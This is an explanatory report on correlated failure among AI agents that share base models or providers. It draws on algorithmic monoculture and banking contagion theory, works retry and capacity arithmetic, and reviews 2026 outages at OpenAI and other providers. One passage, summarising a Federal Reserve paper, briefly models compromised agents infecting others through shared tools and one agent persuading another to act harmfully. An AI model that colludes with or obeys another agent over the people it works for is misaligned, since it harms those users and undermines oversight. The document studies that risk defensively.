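Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it works as intended. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately than either recruiter. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

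If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets the second name on the list the first firm used, whereas if both use recruiters, it gets a separate ranking. A separate ranking helps under two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate recruiters disagree about the best candidate, each one's first choice is better on average than their second. The second is that a firm does better when the competitor that hires before it uses a less accurate ranking, because good candidates are more likely to remain.

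Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under these conditions, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would do better if neither used it. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver.

The loss from sharing an algorithm may be small. In one of the paper's examples it was about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average value of a hire fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, there was no loss. If the algorithm is accurate enough, both firms gain from sharing it, because they make better hires from one nearly perfect ranking than from two poor ones.

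*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, the best achievable total value is at most twice the total when each firm pursues its own interest. The proof requires that no hire has negative value and that each source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Kleinberg and Raghavan had shown that the total can be negative if bad hires can have negative value.

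*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms and many applicants, where applicants also have preferences. If firms evaluate applicants independently, a strong applicant whom one firm underrates will probably impress another. As the number of firms grows, the strongest applicants get almost all the places, provided extreme errors are rare enough. Firms therefore do worse with a shared algorithm, and by more than the two-firm model suggests.

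Applicants do better on average under a shared algorithm, because anyone who scores well with one firm scores well with all of them and can take their first choice. The number of people hired is the same whether or not firms share an algorithm, because the number of places is fixed. This weakens the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out, but a shared algorithm does change who is shut out. If it underrates a strong applicant, every firm does too, and a weaker applicant is hired instead.

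These results apply to some AI agents better than to others. Agents that screen job applicants or bid for the same limited stock compete in roughly the way the models assume. Refund agents don't, because shops have no fixed number of refunds to share out. A more accurate shared model would make fewer refund mistakes on average, but when it did make one, no other customer would gain, and a customer with the same complaint at another shop could get the same wrong answer.

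## What financial systemic-risk theory says about shared suppliers

Economists who study banking crises distinguish two ways that many firms can fail at once. In contagion, one firm's failure causes the next, as when a bank fails because another bank did not repay it. In common exposure, a single shock hits all the firms directly, as when two banks fail because both lent against houses that lost value. Each would fail even if it had no dealings with the others.

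Most failures of model providers are common exposure for their customers, because a broken login system, an unannounced change or a withdrawn model affects each customer directly. Contagion requires a link through which trouble spreads from one firm to another. It can spread through demand, if customers of a failed provider send their requests to its competitors and overload them, or through information, if one firm's agent acts on a wrong answer from another firm's agent.

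The remedies differ too. Limiting how much traffic can move between providers would slow contagion but would not help a thousand agents that all call the same broken endpoint.

### How losses spread between banks

*Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) showed how a small shock can bankrupt a whole banking system. In its model, banks in four regions keep some money in cash and put the rest into long-term investments, which pay more but lose much of their value if sold early. Withdrawals are heavy in some regions when they are light in others, so banks hold deposits with one another and draw on them when their own customers want cash. This works as long as total withdrawals stay at their usual level.

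Suppose withdrawals in region A are slightly higher than anyone planned for, leaving the whole system short of cash. Every bank would rather call in its deposits at other banks than sell its investments early. These calls cancel out, so the banks in region A have to sell at a loss. If that doesn't raise enough, they fail, and anyone with deposits in them loses money.

The pattern of deposits determines how far the crisis spreads. If the regions form a ring, with each holding deposits in only one neighbour, a single region bears the whole loss. If that region fails too, the loss grows at each step until all four are bankrupt. If each region spreads its deposits over the other three, the same shock can stop at region A. If the regions exchange deposits only in pairs, the crisis cannot spread beyond the affected pair. These results assume that the banks gave the shock zero probability, since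 otherwise they might have kept more cash. *Financial Contagion Revisited* (2017) extends the result on small shocks to more general networks.

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2011) proves that spreading a loss among banks stops helping when the loss is large. Suppose ten banks each have $5 million to spare after paying wages, taxes and other debts that come first, and each owes equal amounts to the other nine. If one bank's investments return $40 million less than usual, it uses up its own $5 million and leaves $35 million of its debts to the others unpaid. Each of the others loses $3.9 million and survives. If the shortfall is $60 million, each of the others loses at least $6.1 million, and all ten banks fail. The threshold is $50 million, the total spare cash in the system.

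Above that point, a system of loosely linked pairs does better than one in which every bank lends to every other. The bank hit by the initial loss brings down its partner, and the rest of the loss falls on employees, tax authorities and others outside the banking network. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England suggested in 2009 that densely connected financial networks are "robust-yet-fragile", and the proof supports this for banks of equal size with large debts to one another.

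### When one provider's customers move to the others

Spare computing capacity is the model provider's equivalent of spare cash. Suppose three providers carry 40%, 35% and 25% of all traffic, and each uses 80% of its capacity. If total traffic is 100 points, their capacities are 50, 43.75 and 31.25 points. If the largest fails, the other two have room for only 15 of its 40 points. If all 40 move to them anyway, they face 100 points of demand with 75 points of capacity, a load of 133%.

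| Provider that fails | Traffic displaced | Room at the other two | Load on them if all of it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 40 | 15 | 133% |
| Middle | 35 | 16.25 | 123% |
| Smallest | 25 | 18.75 | 107% |

Even the smallest provider is too large for the others to replace. If all providers run at the same utilisation u, the others can absorb a failure only when the failed provider's share is at most 1 − u. At 80% utilisation, that limit is 20%. To cover the loss of the largest provider in this example, all three would have to run at 60% utilisation or below, normally leaving at least 40% of their machines idle.

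Moving traffic still reduces the total number of failed requests. If nobody switches, the largest provider's customers lose all 40 points and everyone else is unaffected. If everybody switches and the remaining providers turn away a quarter of all requests at random, the largest provider's customers lose only 10 points, but the other providers' customers lose 15. The total falls from 40 to 25, but the outage reaches every customer in the market. A firm that sets up automatic failover has little reason to consider the other providers' customers. Similarly, in a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, banks that lend take account of the effect on their own creditors but not on their creditors' creditors.

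The load on each remaining provider depends on which backup customers use as well as on the amount of traffic. The 133% figure holds if displaced customers divide between the remaining providers in proportion to the providers' size. If popular gateways all list the middle provider as the second choice, it has 75 points of demand and 43.75 points of capacity, a load of 171%, while the smallest provider stays at 80%. This resembles the ring of banks, where one neighbour bears the whole loss.

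Retries raise the load further without getting more work done. If customers send each refused request up to two more times, each attempt has about a 63% chance of refusal, and a quarter of requests still fail all three attempts. The two remaining providers would receive about 203 points of traffic, or 270% of their capacity. If refusing requests uses computing power, they would serve fewer than 75 points. A provider whose software handles overload badly could stop altogether, in which case one provider's outage would have caused another's. Users who switched providers may have made matters worse on September 3, 2026, which the account of outages at several providers covers.

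These numbers are illustrative, and in practice less traffic would probably move, because some firms have no second provider and some tasks can wait. Providers also set usage limits for each customer, and a firm that suddenly sends its whole workload to its backup may hit them. Those limits protect the provider's other customers, much as weak links between banks contain a large loss, but they also mean that the backup may not take the firm's full workload when the firm most needs it. Backup contracts redistribute capacity without adding any, just as the deposits in Allen and Gale's model move cash to where it is short without creating more.

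### When the best choice for each firm is the same

In a 2011 *Nature* paper, Haldane and the zoologist Robert May compared the banking system to an ecosystem. They drew on models of food webs and infectious disease to argue that regulators should look at the stability of the whole system as well as the health of each bank. Discover's *How Was the Financial Meltdown of 2008 Like a Collapsing Ecosystem?* illustrates the danger of uniformity with a huge farm of nearly identical bean plants, all vulnerable to the same pest. Banks that hold similar assets also share a weakness.

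Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets* reports that the physicist Neil Johnson, writing in the same issue of *Nature*, called for rigorous statistical validation of any such model before anyone bases policy on it. The economist Thomas Lux was more receptive and thought existing knowledge of network structures was essential to studying systemic risk in banking. Johnson's objection also applies to using banking models for AI providers, about which there is even less data.

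*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) showed that banks can become more likely to fail together because each has made itself safer. A bank lowers its own risk by spreading its money over several assets, but if all banks do so in the same way, the same losses can make them all fail.

Suppose there are two banks and two investments, and a bank fails if it loses more than 40% of its money. Each investment has a 9% chance of losing half its value and a 1% chance of losing all of it, independently of the other. If each bank holds a different investment, each has a 10% chance of failing, and both fail 1% of the time. If both banks split their money equally between the two investments, each fails only 2.8% of the time, but they always fail together. Diversifying is better for each bank, but it is worse for the public if losing both banks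 does more than ten times as much damage as losing one.

Firms that choose a model provider face a simpler version of this problem. Suppose provider A is down 0.5% of the time and provider B is down 1% of the time, independently, and they are otherwise equal. Each firm does best by choosing A, but if they all do, they are all down together 0.5% of the time. If half used B instead, average downtime would rise to 0.75%, but all firms would be down together only 0.005% of the time. The split is better for society if an outage at every firm does more than about three times as much damage as an outage at half of them.

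That condition probably does not hold for refund agents, because twice as many late refunds are roughly twice as bad. It is more plausible for hospitals, which can send patients elsewhere only while other hospitals are working. In either case, a firm that chooses B bears the extra downtime itself, while most of the benefit goes to others. In the hiring models of algorithmic monoculture, a better shared algorithm could do harm only if firms competed for the same candidates. Here, sharing a provider can do harm even without competition if damage grows faster than the number of firms affected.

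Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage banks to diversify in different ways from one another. For AI agents, this would mean that firms with the same main provider choose different backups. If every firm picks A as its main provider and B as its backup, each is safer than with A alone, but if A fails, B receives all of A's traffic at once.

### Agents that share a base model

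*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies this kind of theory directly to AI agents. It treats a fleet of agents on one base model as having a "failure correlation near one". The paper, from August, is preliminary and gives only the views of Nagaraj and Lee, who are researchers at the Federal Reserve.

Their own simulation has a much weaker correlation. It estimates the reserve needed to cover an agent's recoverable financial losses at the 99% level. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs $153, because large losses rarely hit many agents at once. If the 256 agents share a model, each needs $782. With a correlation of one, each would still need $2,245, so the shared-model fleet gets about 70% of the saving that independent agents get.

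The simulation's settings explain the gap. An attack or similar event puts each agent into a dangerous state 3% of the time. The model links these events through a hidden common factor, with a correlation of 0.55 between the underlying risk scores of any two agents. So when one agent is in the dangerous state, another has only about a 23% chance of being in it. At a correlation near one, that chance would be close to 100%.

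How near the true correlation comes to one depends on the type of failure:

- In a complete outage of an endpoint, agents that call it and have no fallback all stop, so the correlation is close to one.
- In a partial outage it is much lower. If a fifth of calls fail at random during incidents that take up 1% of the time, the correlation between two agents' simultaneous calls is about 0.2.
- For wrong answers from an unchanged model, it was 0.29 in the earlier refund example, where two agents received the same request, and it could be near zero for agents with unrelated work.
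- A silent change reaches every user of the endpoint, but each agent gives a different answer only on requests where the old and new behaviour differ.

The main argument of Nagaraj and Lee does not depend on the assumption. They prove that a shared shock sets a minimum level of risk that adding agents cannot remove. In their example, each agent causes 0.15 units of harm on average from its own unrelated faults, and a shared shock adds one unit to every agent 3% of the time. Average harm is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. They measure the danger of bad periods by averaging harm over the worst 5% of cases. In a very large fleet, the unrelated faults average out, but the shock occurs in three fifths of those cases, so the result is 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75. If the shock reached only a fifth of the agents, the result would be 0.27, still well above the average harm of 0.156, and adding agents would not lower it.

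Moving half the agents to a second provider with equally frequent but independent shocks would lower this measure only from 0.75 to 0.66. Shocks to the whole fleet would become very rare, but shocks to half of it would happen nearly 6% of the time and account for most of the worst 5%.

Nagaraj and Lee also model contagion, in which a compromised agent can compromise others through shared tools or passwords. If each compromised agent infects fewer than one other on average, the outbreak stays small. If each infects two, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into four isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one group to 20% of the fleet. Outbreaks can also spread through messages between agents, because one agent can persuade another to do something harmful. A fleet that looks safe at 0.8 infections per agent through its tools becomes unsafe if messages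 add another 0.4, because the total is then 1.2.

Using different models would not remove every common risk. The paper also considers agents that share no model and suffer only unrelated faults, but that react to the average behaviour of the others, and react more strongly under stress. The fleet then has bad periods that affect every agent. Trading agents might behave this way, and experiments with simulated trading offer some evidence on whether they do. The paper assumes that reactions strengthen under stress and suggests an experiment to test this.

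None of the numbers in the paper comes from a real deployment, and Nagaraj and Lee call calibration the main unsolved problem. A fleet may have had only one fleet-wide failure to calibrate against, or none. The two also warn that failure totals alone cannot distinguish a hidden common cause from contagion or from agents reacting to one another. Similarly, if two providers had outages in the same hour, their status pages would look much the same whether a shared supplier had failed or one provider's customers had switched to the other and overloaded it.

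### Where the comparison with banks fails

Banks owe each other money, but model providers mostly do not depend on each other's payments. When a bank fails, its creditors have already made the loan and cannot refuse the loss. When a provider fails, its competitors lose nothing and may gain customers. They can turn away the extra demand, so contagion between providers depends on how well each one limits the demand it accepts. Theorems about debt networks therefore do not automatically apply to model providers. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly expect the shape of a financial network to matter differently when trouble spreads through forced sales or the withdrawal of funding instead of unpaid debts.

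Model providers also recover much faster than banks. A bankrupt bank may take years to wind up, and money lost by selling assets early does not come back. A provider can often restore service in minutes or hours with the same machines and model, and many requests can wait. An interrupted agent task can cause lost work and duplicate payments, which are the closest equivalents to the losses from early sales, but a well-designed harness can prevent much of this.

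This difference weakens one of the policy conclusions in Nagaraj and Lee. They argue that only prevention can reduce the shared risk of irreversible harm, such as a leak of customer data, because a cash reserve cannot undo it. Their proof assumes that nobody can catch the harmful action in time, and they acknowledge that the result weakens if human review sometimes stops it. Detection and repair help in an ordinary outage, where most of the harm is delay. The argument applies better to a silent change that leads many agents to take harmful actions before anyone notices.

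A model provider short of computing capacity cannot be rescued as quickly as a bank short of cash. A central bank can act as lender of last resort by creating money and lending it to a sound bank, and its promise to do so may calm depositors enough that it never has to lend. Nobody can create computing capacity in an afternoon, and promising more does not help a provider handle the requests it already has. During a shortage, a provider can only reassign its existing machines, for example by pausing the training of new models, delaying work that is not urgent, restricting free users or serving a smaller model. Serving a smaller model keeps replies coming but changes what the customers' agents receive.

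## Outages at a single provider

OpenAI publishes accounts of some of its outages, with times, causes and repairs. Eight of these accounts, from February to July 2026, describe about 15 hours of disruption. Only two of the outages began with a shortage of machines to run the models. The other six began in the login, routing and network systems that requests also depend on.

Four of the eight outages disrupted OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. These four lasted about 11 hours in total and matter most to agents like the shop's. The other four mainly affected ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

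### Shortages of machines

On February 10, paying ChatGPT users got errors for 105 minutes. OpenAI had earlier reassigned some machines, and the group that served GPT-5.2 to paid plans had not regained its full capacity when demand rose in the morning (OpenAI, 2026). Engineers turned on load shedding (refusing some requests so that others succeed), disabled some automatic retries, and added machines. Some of the added machines came from another service tier and had incompatible settings, which caused a few more errors until engineers removed those machines.

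OpenAI's API outage of March 4 lasted 30 minutes. A circuit breaker, a safety mechanism that halts an operation when something looks wrong, had paused changes to which machines run which models. Automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. OpenAI explains that when the pause ended, the queued changes all ran at the same time and took many machines out of service. Engineers then reassigned machines by hand.

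GPT-4o mini was affected most on March 4, but GPT-4.1, o3, the GPT-5 series and the Codex models also had errors or delays. All of them depended on the same scheduling system. A company whose fallback was a second OpenAI model could therefore have had errors or delays with both.

### Failures on the way to the model

On February 12, a routine software update deleted a setting that servers needed to route requests. The affected servers were handling most of ChatGPT's traffic, and OpenAI reports that successful requests fell by about 35% in the first five minutes. Some Codex tasks also failed. The problem lasted 20 minutes and mostly fixed itself, because the update then started new copies of the software with the correct setting.

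A routing mistake also caused the outage of July 14. A configuration change sent far more of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity than OpenAI intended. For 40 minutes, users could not load the site or sign in. OpenAI reversed the change at 5:18 p.m. Pacific time, and service returned to normal about a minute later.

On June 2, a new configuration made an internal OpenAI service repeatedly open connections to a shared system until that system ran short of capacity. The disruption lasted two and a quarter hours. OpenAI says that API requests waited a long time before a model began processing them, ChatGPT users had trouble logging in, and Codex refused requests with error 429. That error normally means that a customer has exceeded a usage limit, but these customers had not. Engineers disabled the configuration and moved traffic elsewhere. A temporary fix restored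 Codex after about 50 minutes, well before the other products recovered.

An agent harness that receives one of these false 429 errors would normally wait, because it appears to have exceeded its rate limit. Switching to another provider might work better. The errors could also inflate statistics such as Datadog's figure for the share of failures caused by capacity limits.

On July 25, an internal service at OpenAI could not retrieve user data because a configuration update did not match the version of the service that was running. Logins and other functions failed across ChatGPT, the API and Codex for 51 minutes. OpenAI restored the old configuration and tried to block the new one, but the block failed because of a bug in the deployment system. An automated process reinstalled the faulty update about an hour and a half later, causing another 34 minutes of errors.

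The longest of the eight outages began on July 23 at a company that supplies some of OpenAI's infrastructure. During routine network maintenance, the supplier's maintenance system wrongly included devices that carried traffic in and out of a region, which caused requests between OpenAI's own services to fail. BTW Media counted 12 API components, two ChatGPT components and four Codex components on the list of affected services.

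OpenAI began moving traffic out of the region after about an hour, and the supplier repaired the network by late morning. Then the supplier's automatic defence against denial-of-service attacks, which are floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a service, started dropping traffic in other regions. OpenAI does not explain what triggered the defence, but a rush of returning traffic can look like an attack. The whole disruption lasted 6 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI did not name the supplier, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* mentions a Microsoft incident report from the same date about its West US region, which may describe the same fault.

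A fault at a supplier can also disable an agent's tools while the model keeps working. According to Anthropic (2026), a fault in Microsoft 365 on November 12 and 13 caused many requests from Claude's email, calendar and search tools to fail for more than 24 hours. Switching models would not have helped an agent that needed Microsoft 365 mailboxes.

Six of OpenAI's eight outages began with a deliberate change by a person or an automated system. Staged releases like CrowdStrike's can catch a bad change early, and OpenAI promised stronger controls of this kind after the June outage. The July 14 and July 25 outages followed within eight weeks, so the new controls either were unfinished or did not cover those changes.

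Agents can sometimes avoid a login failure because software usually uses an API key, a secret code, instead of signing in as a person does. During a 55-minute Codex outage on September 25, OpenAI told users that logging in with an API key would restore access, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), a log compiled from the company's status notices. A key doesn't help when the fault is in something that both methods depend on, as on July 25.

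### How retries keep a service down

On April 20, ChatGPT failed for an hour and 42 minutes for some users, mostly in South America, India and Europe. OpenAI attributes this to an overload in the system that checks whether requests are authorised. A temporary fault behind that system exposed its lack of spare capacity. Retries and the system's caching and routing then added to the load, and the system could not recover without intervention.

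Some users also saw a prompt to log in again. Unnecessary logins would have added to the load on the login systems, and OpenAI later said it would stop this kind of error from triggering them. To end the outage, engineers reversed changes that had increased traffic, gradually moved requests to healthier machines and added capacity. They also kept the results of earlier checks for longer to reduce the number of new ones.

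Retries help explain why the April 20 outage continued after its trigger had passed, while the July 14 outage ended a minute after engineers removed its cause.

A single retry is often useful, as in the earlier refund batch, but several layers may retry the same request independently, which multiplies the attempts. Suppose the shop's harness makes up to three attempts at each model call. Its gateway makes up to three attempts for each of those, and the provider's routing system makes up to three for each request it receives. If every attempt fails, one call becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts at the last system in the chain. In general, L layers that each make up to k attempts can turn one request into as many as k^L attempts.

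The increase is much smaller when most attempts succeed. If each attempt fails independently with probability f, the average number of attempts per request is (1 − f^(k^L)) / (1 − f). For three layers with three attempts each:

| Share of attempts that fail | Average attempts per request |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 27 |

A company that watches its traffic on ordinary days will therefore hardly notice its retries.

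Retries can also keep a service down after the original fault has gone. Suppose a login service can do 100 units of work per second. A successful check takes one unit, and a failed check takes half a unit because the service has usually started on it before the sender gives up. Normal demand is 80 checks per second. Then a fault makes every check fail for five minutes. If senders try each check three times, 240 checks arrive per second. Those failed checks take 120 units of work per second, which is more than the service can do, so checks can keep failing after the fault has gone.

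When engineers repair the fault, the service needs 120 units per second just to fail all 240 checks. It has only 100, so it can't complete any requests. Each request still fails all three attempts, and the overload continues even though new requests arrive at the same rate as before the fault.

There are several ways out:

- A lower retry limit reduces the load directly. With two attempts per request, 160 checks arrive per second, and the service can complete 40 of them while 120 fail. Each success means one fewer retry, so the load falls and the service recovers.
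- Load shedding makes failure cheaper. If the service refuses excess checks at the door for a twentieth of a unit each, it can complete about 93 per second, which is more than the 80 new requests.
- A circuit breaker in the sender's software stops all calls for a while after repeated failures, then tries a few to see whether the service is back.
- Backoff means waiting longer before each new attempt, for example one second, then two, then four.

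Backoff helps most in a short fault, because many requests succeed before they have used all their attempts. In a long fault, it mainly delays the load, because a request that makes three attempts still sends all three to the service. The waiting times should also vary at random, since a thousand harnesses that fail together and wait exactly 60 seconds will all retry at the same time.

Another safeguard is to cap retries as a share of normal traffic. If each of three layers can add at most 10%, the total load rises by at most a third (1.1³ ≈ 1.33) instead of 27-fold. Letting only one layer retry is simpler, but the shop may not be able to ensure this because it cannot see what its provider's internal systems do.

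*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a study by Microsoft engineers, gives some evidence that these measures work in practice. After bursts of demand overwhelmed image and reasoning models, the team capped the number of waiting requests, improved backoff and limited how much each customer could send. Refusals and timeouts fell and the service stabilised. The team also changed the number of machines and how it grouped requests, so the case does not show how much each measure contributed.

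OpenAI mentions retries in its accounts of February 10, February 12 and April 20, but it does not say how much traffic they added either. It identifies them as a reason the service could not recover only in the April 20 account.

Postponed work can also cause a surge. If a thousand firms' harnesses save their progress during an outage and all resume when it ends, the provider faces its normal demand plus the backlog, much as OpenAI's queued changes ran together on March 4. Running the backlog gradually avoids the surge but makes some tasks late. During an outage on November 13, Anthropic warned that scheduled tasks could run more than two hours late and that it had skipped some. Skipping a task adds no load, but if the task is the shop's nightly refund batch, customers don't get their money until somebody notices.

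### How often services fail and for how long

Researchers have compiled larger sets of incidents than OpenAI's eight accounts. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers every notice that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published by the end of August 2024, a total of 542 incident reports across eight services. The data predate most of today's agents and models, so they are best read as a historical record.

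The median incident took 1.23 hours to resolve for OpenAI's API and 0.77 hours for Anthropic's. The means were much higher, at 2.56 and 2.81 hours respectively, because a few incidents lasted far longer than the rest. More than 90% ended within ten hours, but 6% to 8% lasted over a day.

Incidents on OpenAI's API started every 5.64 days on average. At that rate, an eight-hour task has a 5.7% chance that an incident will start while it is running. The chance of the task being interrupted would be lower, because many incidents affected only some users.

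The incidents also came in clusters. The median gap between them was two days, compared with about 3.9 days if they had started at random at a steady rate. Part of the difference may come from incidents becoming more frequent over the years. Clustering would make the period just after an outage, when many interrupted agents resume, riskier than average. For example, the outage of July 25, 2026 was OpenAI's fourth incident in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026).

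About 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of the services that Chu and colleagues tracked, while only 8% of OpenAI's affected all four of its services and 58% affected just one. Chu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that OpenAI isolates its services from one another better. But they had to rely on each company's own list of affected services, so some of the difference could come from how the companies fill in those lists.

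### What breaks inside a provider

Ranganathan and colleagues used internal records to classify all 156 high-severity incidents on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models, from April to June 2025, by cause. When they relabelled a sample of 31 incidents, the labels agreed about 90% of the time. The software that runs the models caused 60% of the incidents, most often through timeouts or a lack of resources. Infrastructure problems, such as faulty machines, caused 20%, and wrong model settings caused 16%. Operational problems, such as bad alerts or uneven routing, caused the remaining 4%.

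This seems to contradict OpenAI's accounts, in which most outages began outside the models' machines, but the two sources probably capture different events. About 96% of the incidents in the Microsoft study affected a single endpoint. OpenAI tends to write about outages that many people noticed, and a fault in a shared login or routing system affects far more people than a fault in one model. Small failures may therefore be much more common than the large ones that stop many firms at once.

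A business can often get around a small failure by switching to another endpoint at the same provider. If the provider's login system fails, the business needs a backup that doesn't depend on it. The first kind of backup helps in more incidents, but the second does more to reduce correlated failure.

An older study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), found a more even mix of causes in Microsoft's services. Its records run from June 2020 to February 2024, before most companies had agents. The researchers drew general statistics from hundreds of thousands of incidents and read a smaller set of severe ones in detail, but Microsoft did not let them publish the exact incident counts. Infrastructure caused 27% of the severe incidents, configuration 25%, faulty code 22%, customers' own mistakes 14% and operating errors 13%.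 In about 15%, the service kept running but gave invalid output, which does not show up in uptime figures.

Engineers rarely waited to find and correct the underlying fault. Only 8% of severe incidents ended with a code fix, although faulty code caused a much larger share. Engineers more often reversed a change or improvised a repair. Another 20% of incidents cleared up without intervention, and in the later study by Ranganathan and colleagues, 48% needed no action beyond monitoring. These figures support waiting briefly before switching models, because switching carries its own risks.

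People noticed 38% of the AI incidents before automatic monitors did, compared with 14% for Microsoft's other cloud services. AI incidents also took about 70% longer to resolve. Chen and colleagues partly blame immature monitoring, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. In the 2025 study, monitors caught 74% of incidents. That may reflect progress, but the study covered a different platform and only severe incidents.

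### What uptime figures leave out

Providers publish the percentage of time each service was available, usually over the past 90 days. The table combines figures from OpenAI's and Anthropic's status pages with those that Notebookcheck recorded on September 4. The percentages on the status pages were lower in June than in August.

| Period (2026 unless stated) | OpenAI API | ChatGPT | Anthropic API | claude.ai |
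|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to March | 99.99% | 99.91% | – | – |
| 90 days to June 10 | – | – | 99.17% | 98.82% |
| 90 days to August 26 | – | – | 99.46% | 99.36% |
| 90 days to September 4 | 99.94% | 99.64% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

The September figures, which cover 90 days, amount to about 78 minutes of downtime for OpenAI's API and 11 hours for Anthropic's. But OpenAI's own accounts describe about eight hours of elevated API errors on just two days in that period, July 23 and July 25. Codex's official uptime was 100%, even though both accounts list it among the affected products.

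These numbers can all be correct, because uptime does not measure how long any particular customer had errors. According to OpenAI's status page, its figures combine all customer tiers, models and types of error. Chu and colleagues found that OpenAI counted a minute of partial outage as only 0.3 minutes of downtime. Even at that rate, eight hours of partial outage would count as 2.4 hours of downtime, so averaging across components or leaving out milder problems probably explains the rest of the difference.

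Averaging can hide a serious outage from customers it did not affect. Suppose a provider reports the average uptime of twelve equally weighted endpoints, and the only downtime in 90 days is 12 hours at one endpoint. The published uptime is 99.95%, but a customer that uses only that endpoint gets 99.4%.

Chu and colleagues found that incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were more common on weekdays and peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time. Ramp's spending data suggest that firms also use their agents mostly on working days. In the extreme case, where all downtime falls within a 40-hour working week, a service with 99.5% uptime is down for 2.1% of working time.

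Counting incidents, by contrast, overstates downtime. Pingoru's log shows at least one open OpenAI incident during 60% of the hours in July, but many entries concern a single feature, and some stay open long after most users have recovered. One September entry records only slow responses from customer support. Severity labels are not much help either. The log classes the September 29 outage as minor, although it lasted more than five hours and affected 32 components, including logins and the API.

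Providers also choose which outages to explain. Of the reports that Chu and colleagues collected, 6% included a postmortem, and Anthropic had published only two for 141 incidents. Anthropic's notices for November 13 describe a login failure followed by wider problems but give no cause for either. OpenAI's detailed accounts are therefore good evidence of how outages can happen, but the proportion due to each cause may not hold for outages in general.

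User complaints provide a check that providers do not control. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports an analysis by Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector. Ookla counted the days on which complaints about a service exceeded ten times that service's median. Four major AI apps together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for two.

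User growth may explain part of Claude's total. Claude had almost no complaints in early 2025, so if Ookla calculated the median over the whole period, having more users could push an ordinary day over the threshold. Still, the complaints and the official figures both suggest Claude was less reliable than ChatGPT in 2026.

In the 2024 figures, Chu and colleagues calculated a higher average availability for Anthropic's API (99.92%) than for OpenAI's (99.82%), though OpenAI's records went back more than two years further. A firm that chose Anthropic as its main provider based on those figures would have had the provider with the lower API uptime in 2026.

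## Outages at several providers at once

On the morning of September 3, 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed for some of their users. Outages at any one of them are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down together (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*). A business that keeps a second provider as its fallback is relying on simultaneous outages staying rare.

### What happened on September 3, 2026

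The times below are in Pacific time and come mainly from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and from WIRED.

| Service | Errors began | Errors ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 a.m. | about 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
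| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m. or later | "A routing error" |

How long all three outages overlapped depends on when OpenAI's ended. OpenAI told WIRED that it had a fix in place by about 8:17, which gives an overlap of about 34 minutes. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) gives 93 minutes, calculated from the companies' incident records. That is the time from OpenAI's first errors at 7:43 to Claude's recovery at 9:16, so Ticong seems to have counted ChatGPT as still affected when Claude recovered.

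Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) suggests a reason for the difference. It reports that OpenAI's status page recorded another period of errors after the routing fix. However, a copy of the page's timeline, Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), shows a single incident that OpenAI opened at 7:58, marked as mitigated at 8:50 and closed at 9:55. Errors may have come back after 8:17, or OpenAI may have left one notice open while the last errors cleared. Gizmodo's *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now* supports the idea that some trouble continued. Gizmodo found that the status page still showed degraded performance, although an OpenAI spokesperson told the site that the mitigation was in place. If the errors mostly ended at 8:50, the overlap was 67 minutes, so the 93 minutes are best read as an upper limit.

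The Claude outage did not affect every model for the same length of time, so few customers would have experienced even that much. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's timeline, which lists the Mythos and Fable models, versions 5 and 5.1, and three versions of Opus. By 8:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had errors. A firm that used Fable 5.1 and kept ChatGPT as its backup was therefore without both for at most about 42 minutes. Sonnet 5 was not on the list, although WIRED reports that it seemed to have brief problems shortly after 9:00. A shop whose refund agent ran on Opus 5 could probably have kept it running on another Anthropic model for most of the morning.

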